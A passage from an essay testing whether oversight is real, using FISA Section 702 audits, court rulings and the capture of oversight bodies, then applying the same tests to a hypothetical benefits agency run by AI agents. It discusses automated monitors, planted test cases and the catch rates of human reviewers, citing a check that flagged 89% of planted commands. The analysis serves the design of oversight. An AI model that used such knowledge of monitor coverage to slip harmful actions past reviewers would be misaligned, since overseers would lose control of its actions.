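The audits covered only searches that the FBI had recorded as searches. One FBI system had a filter that listed the people in contact with a target, and a user could select someone from the list and read that person's messages. The Justice Department eventually concluded that each selection was a new search of the raw data rather than a way of sorting earlier results. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, but the department had no historical data to show whether those searches had been proper.

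This makes the compliance rate hard to interpret. In a separate audit that the FISC cited, 31 of 4,732 recorded searches for Americans broke the rule, a compliance rate of 99.3%. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter had run another 5,000 unrecorded searches and a tenth of them were improper. The true rate would then have been 94.5%. Nobody knows how many searches the filter actually ran or how many were improper.

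A similar problem reportedly arose later. On March 17, 2026, the court approved another year of surveillance in a ruling that remains secret. According to press accounts collected in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court objected to filters that let analysts access Americans' messages without the required approvals and records, and ordered the government to rebuild the filters. The Justice Department reportedly appealed. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Central Intelligence Agency had similar tools, according to the Brennan Center.

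By law, the government had until September 13 to publish the ruling or a summary of its legal conclusions. It had done neither by late October, when two senators accused it of hiding the ruling while it sought renewal of the law. EPIC, a privacy group, has sued for a copy.

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the surveillance continues because orders already in force last until they expire. The Brennan Center calculates that they will expire on March 17, 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need an individual order for each target. If each application took one hour of a judge's time, 349,823 applications would take all 11 judges about 16 years of full-time work, so the program would have to become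 far smaller.

Supporters of Section 702 hope to attach its renewal to the annual defense bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the question was still open on November 18. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, a senior Democrat who supports the program, wants a vote before the newly elected Congress takes office because he expects that Congress to pass a very different version. An expiry date forces a decision, but supporters of renewal can still try to influence which Congress makes it.

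### Whether the oversight is real

Defenders of the program can cite considerable evidence of oversight. In February 2025 the court refused the proposed certification on drugs because two agencies' rules didn't protect Americans' information well enough. It approved an amended version seven weeks later. Justice Department staff review every NSA decision to target someone, and the court receives a report of every breach they identify. *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026), from the Senate Republican Leader's office, calls this more oversight than any other intelligence tool in the world receives. The DOJ OIG credits oversight with revealing the FBI's past violations.

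Critics reply that the government is largely checking itself, and that the rules keep failing in ways that are discovered late. The court has repeatedly found serious faults but has kept approving the surveillance. In its March 2025 opinion, the court said the evidence didn't fully support the government's conclusion that one kind of NSA search followed the rules. It still approved the certifications, while asking for more information.

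Section 702 passes the exclusion test for Americans. The NSA has to stop collecting when it learns that a target is American or is in the United States, and this happens often enough for the limit to matter. In three months of 2024, the NSA reported 889 such cases late, including some in which it couldn't determine where the target was. The limits protect foreigners abroad much less, because "foreign intelligence" includes information related to the conduct of US foreign affairs.

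Independent discovery is much weaker. The Justice Department lawyers who audit the FBI don't work for it, and they found both the rise in improper searches and the first filter. But they answer to the Attorney General, who also signs the certifications. The other sources rely on the department's work, though an outsider could mistake them for separate confirmations. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau's searches were over 99% compliant "per the FISA Court itself", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*. But the court was summarizing the department's audits. The inspector general's figure of 98.6% also rests on the department's judgments about which searches were proper.

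The published rates don't answer the question that planted cases would, because they come from audits of real searches and don't show how many violations the auditors missed. The government could estimate this without planting anything. An FBI audit office and the Justice Department have both been reviewing every recorded search for an American, which the DOJ OIG considers a possible duplication of effort. Yet two independent audits of the same searches make it possible to estimate the violations that neither found:

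total violations ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

If one office found 20 violations, the other found 25, and 10 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 50. The offices would have found 35 of those together and missed about 15. The estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same kinds of violation, and it can't include searches that the FBI never recorded.

There have clearly been consequences, since the court and Congress changed how the FBI searches, and the court refused a certification until the agencies amended it. The expiry in June is poor evidence of consequences because Democrats had refused to back an extension while they objected to the acting intelligence director, and the surveillance continued anyway.

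Section 702 as a whole isn't a hollow authorization, because its limits have changed what the agencies do. But the rules on approval and audit had no effect on searches made through the filters until someone recognized those as searches. An authorization can be hollow for only some of the actions it covers, so an outsider should apply the tests to each important kind of action separately.

### Capture and dependence on the operator

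Capture occurs when an oversight body comes to serve the people it oversees. This can happen without corruption, such as when the body depends on the operator for information or the operator's superiors control its members' jobs.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews US surveillance programs for their effect on ordinary people. Its 2026 report found that Section 702 has "robust" protections. *Wyden Calls for Reforms to FISA Section 702*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, points out that the board's only remaining member wrote the report after President Trump had fired others. Wyden, a longtime critic of the program, calls the firings illegal. The report may be right, but readers have less reason to rely on a favorable finding when its author has watched colleagues lose their posts. Utah's prescription pilot had a milder form of the same weakness, because the reviewing physicians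 worked for the company they were grading.

Even judges with secure jobs depend on what the government tells them. The NSA's 889 late reports followed its move to a new reporting system, up from 63 in the three months before. Because of a coding error, an FBI system kept some 72 million items it should have deleted, and staff opened 130,514 of them after their deletion dates. The court could respond only after the government noticed and reported the problem. In another FBI program, known as assessments, the bureau relies on staff to report their own breaches. Nextgov's *FBI gathered intelligence on reporters, religious orgs using 'assessment' authority* (2026) reports that the FBI told the GAO that self-reporting probably undercounts breaches.

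An authorizing body can also have too few staff to read the records it receives. The FBI's audit office has had more than a dozen vacancies at a time, and in March 2025 its staff learned that the office would become part of another division and lose its own assistant director. At the benefits agency, the automated check might send 500 cases a day to caseworkers, or 15,000 a month. If the authorizing body spent three hours a month on those records, it would have about 0.7 seconds for each.

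The body would therefore read a summary, and whoever wrote it would decide what the body learned. To guard against this, the body can choose 20 cases at random and read the original records, which would take an hour at 3 minutes each. If the summary misdescribed a tenth of all cases, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one misdescribed case. The body should also receive complaints and planted-case results directly, and the department that runs the agents shouldn't be able to cut its budget or dismiss its members.

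### The agency under either arrangement

The table applies the tests to three ways of running the benefits agency. The results are invented.

| Test | Full review by reflex | One-line class approval | Class approval with enforced limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Clerks can refuse any change but seldom refuse a harmful one | "Agents may maintain accounts" rules out nothing they do | The payment system refuses a tester's 51% cut |
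| Independent discovery | Managers report how many changes the clerks refused | The department reports its own mistakes | Outside auditors draw samples, and complaints go straight to the body |
| Planted cases | Clerks catch 7 of 50 | Nobody looks, so all 50 go through | The check and the caseworkers together catch 40 of 50 |
| Consequences | A clerk refuses one bad change, and the agents repeat the mistake the next day | The body renews the order without discussion | The body suspends adjustments based on a new form |

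Full review by reflex would be the hardest of the three for an outsider to recognize as hollow. The agency could show 834 reviewers at work, 5,000 hours of review a day and a named person's approval on every change. A journalist would probably spot the problem with the one-line order in an afternoon, because it has no such evidence behind it.

The agency's earlier plan needed only 71 reviewers, for large payment adjustments, account closures and whatever the automated check flagged. Suppose the check flags 89% of the harmful changes in the authorized classes, as Anthropic's did with planted commands. The number of harmful changes stopped each day then depends mainly on the reviewers' catch rate:

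| Reviewers' catch rate | 834 reviewers check every change | 71 reviewers and an automated check |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1.4 of 10 | 1.4 of 10 |
| 80% | 8 of 10 | 7.7 of 10 |
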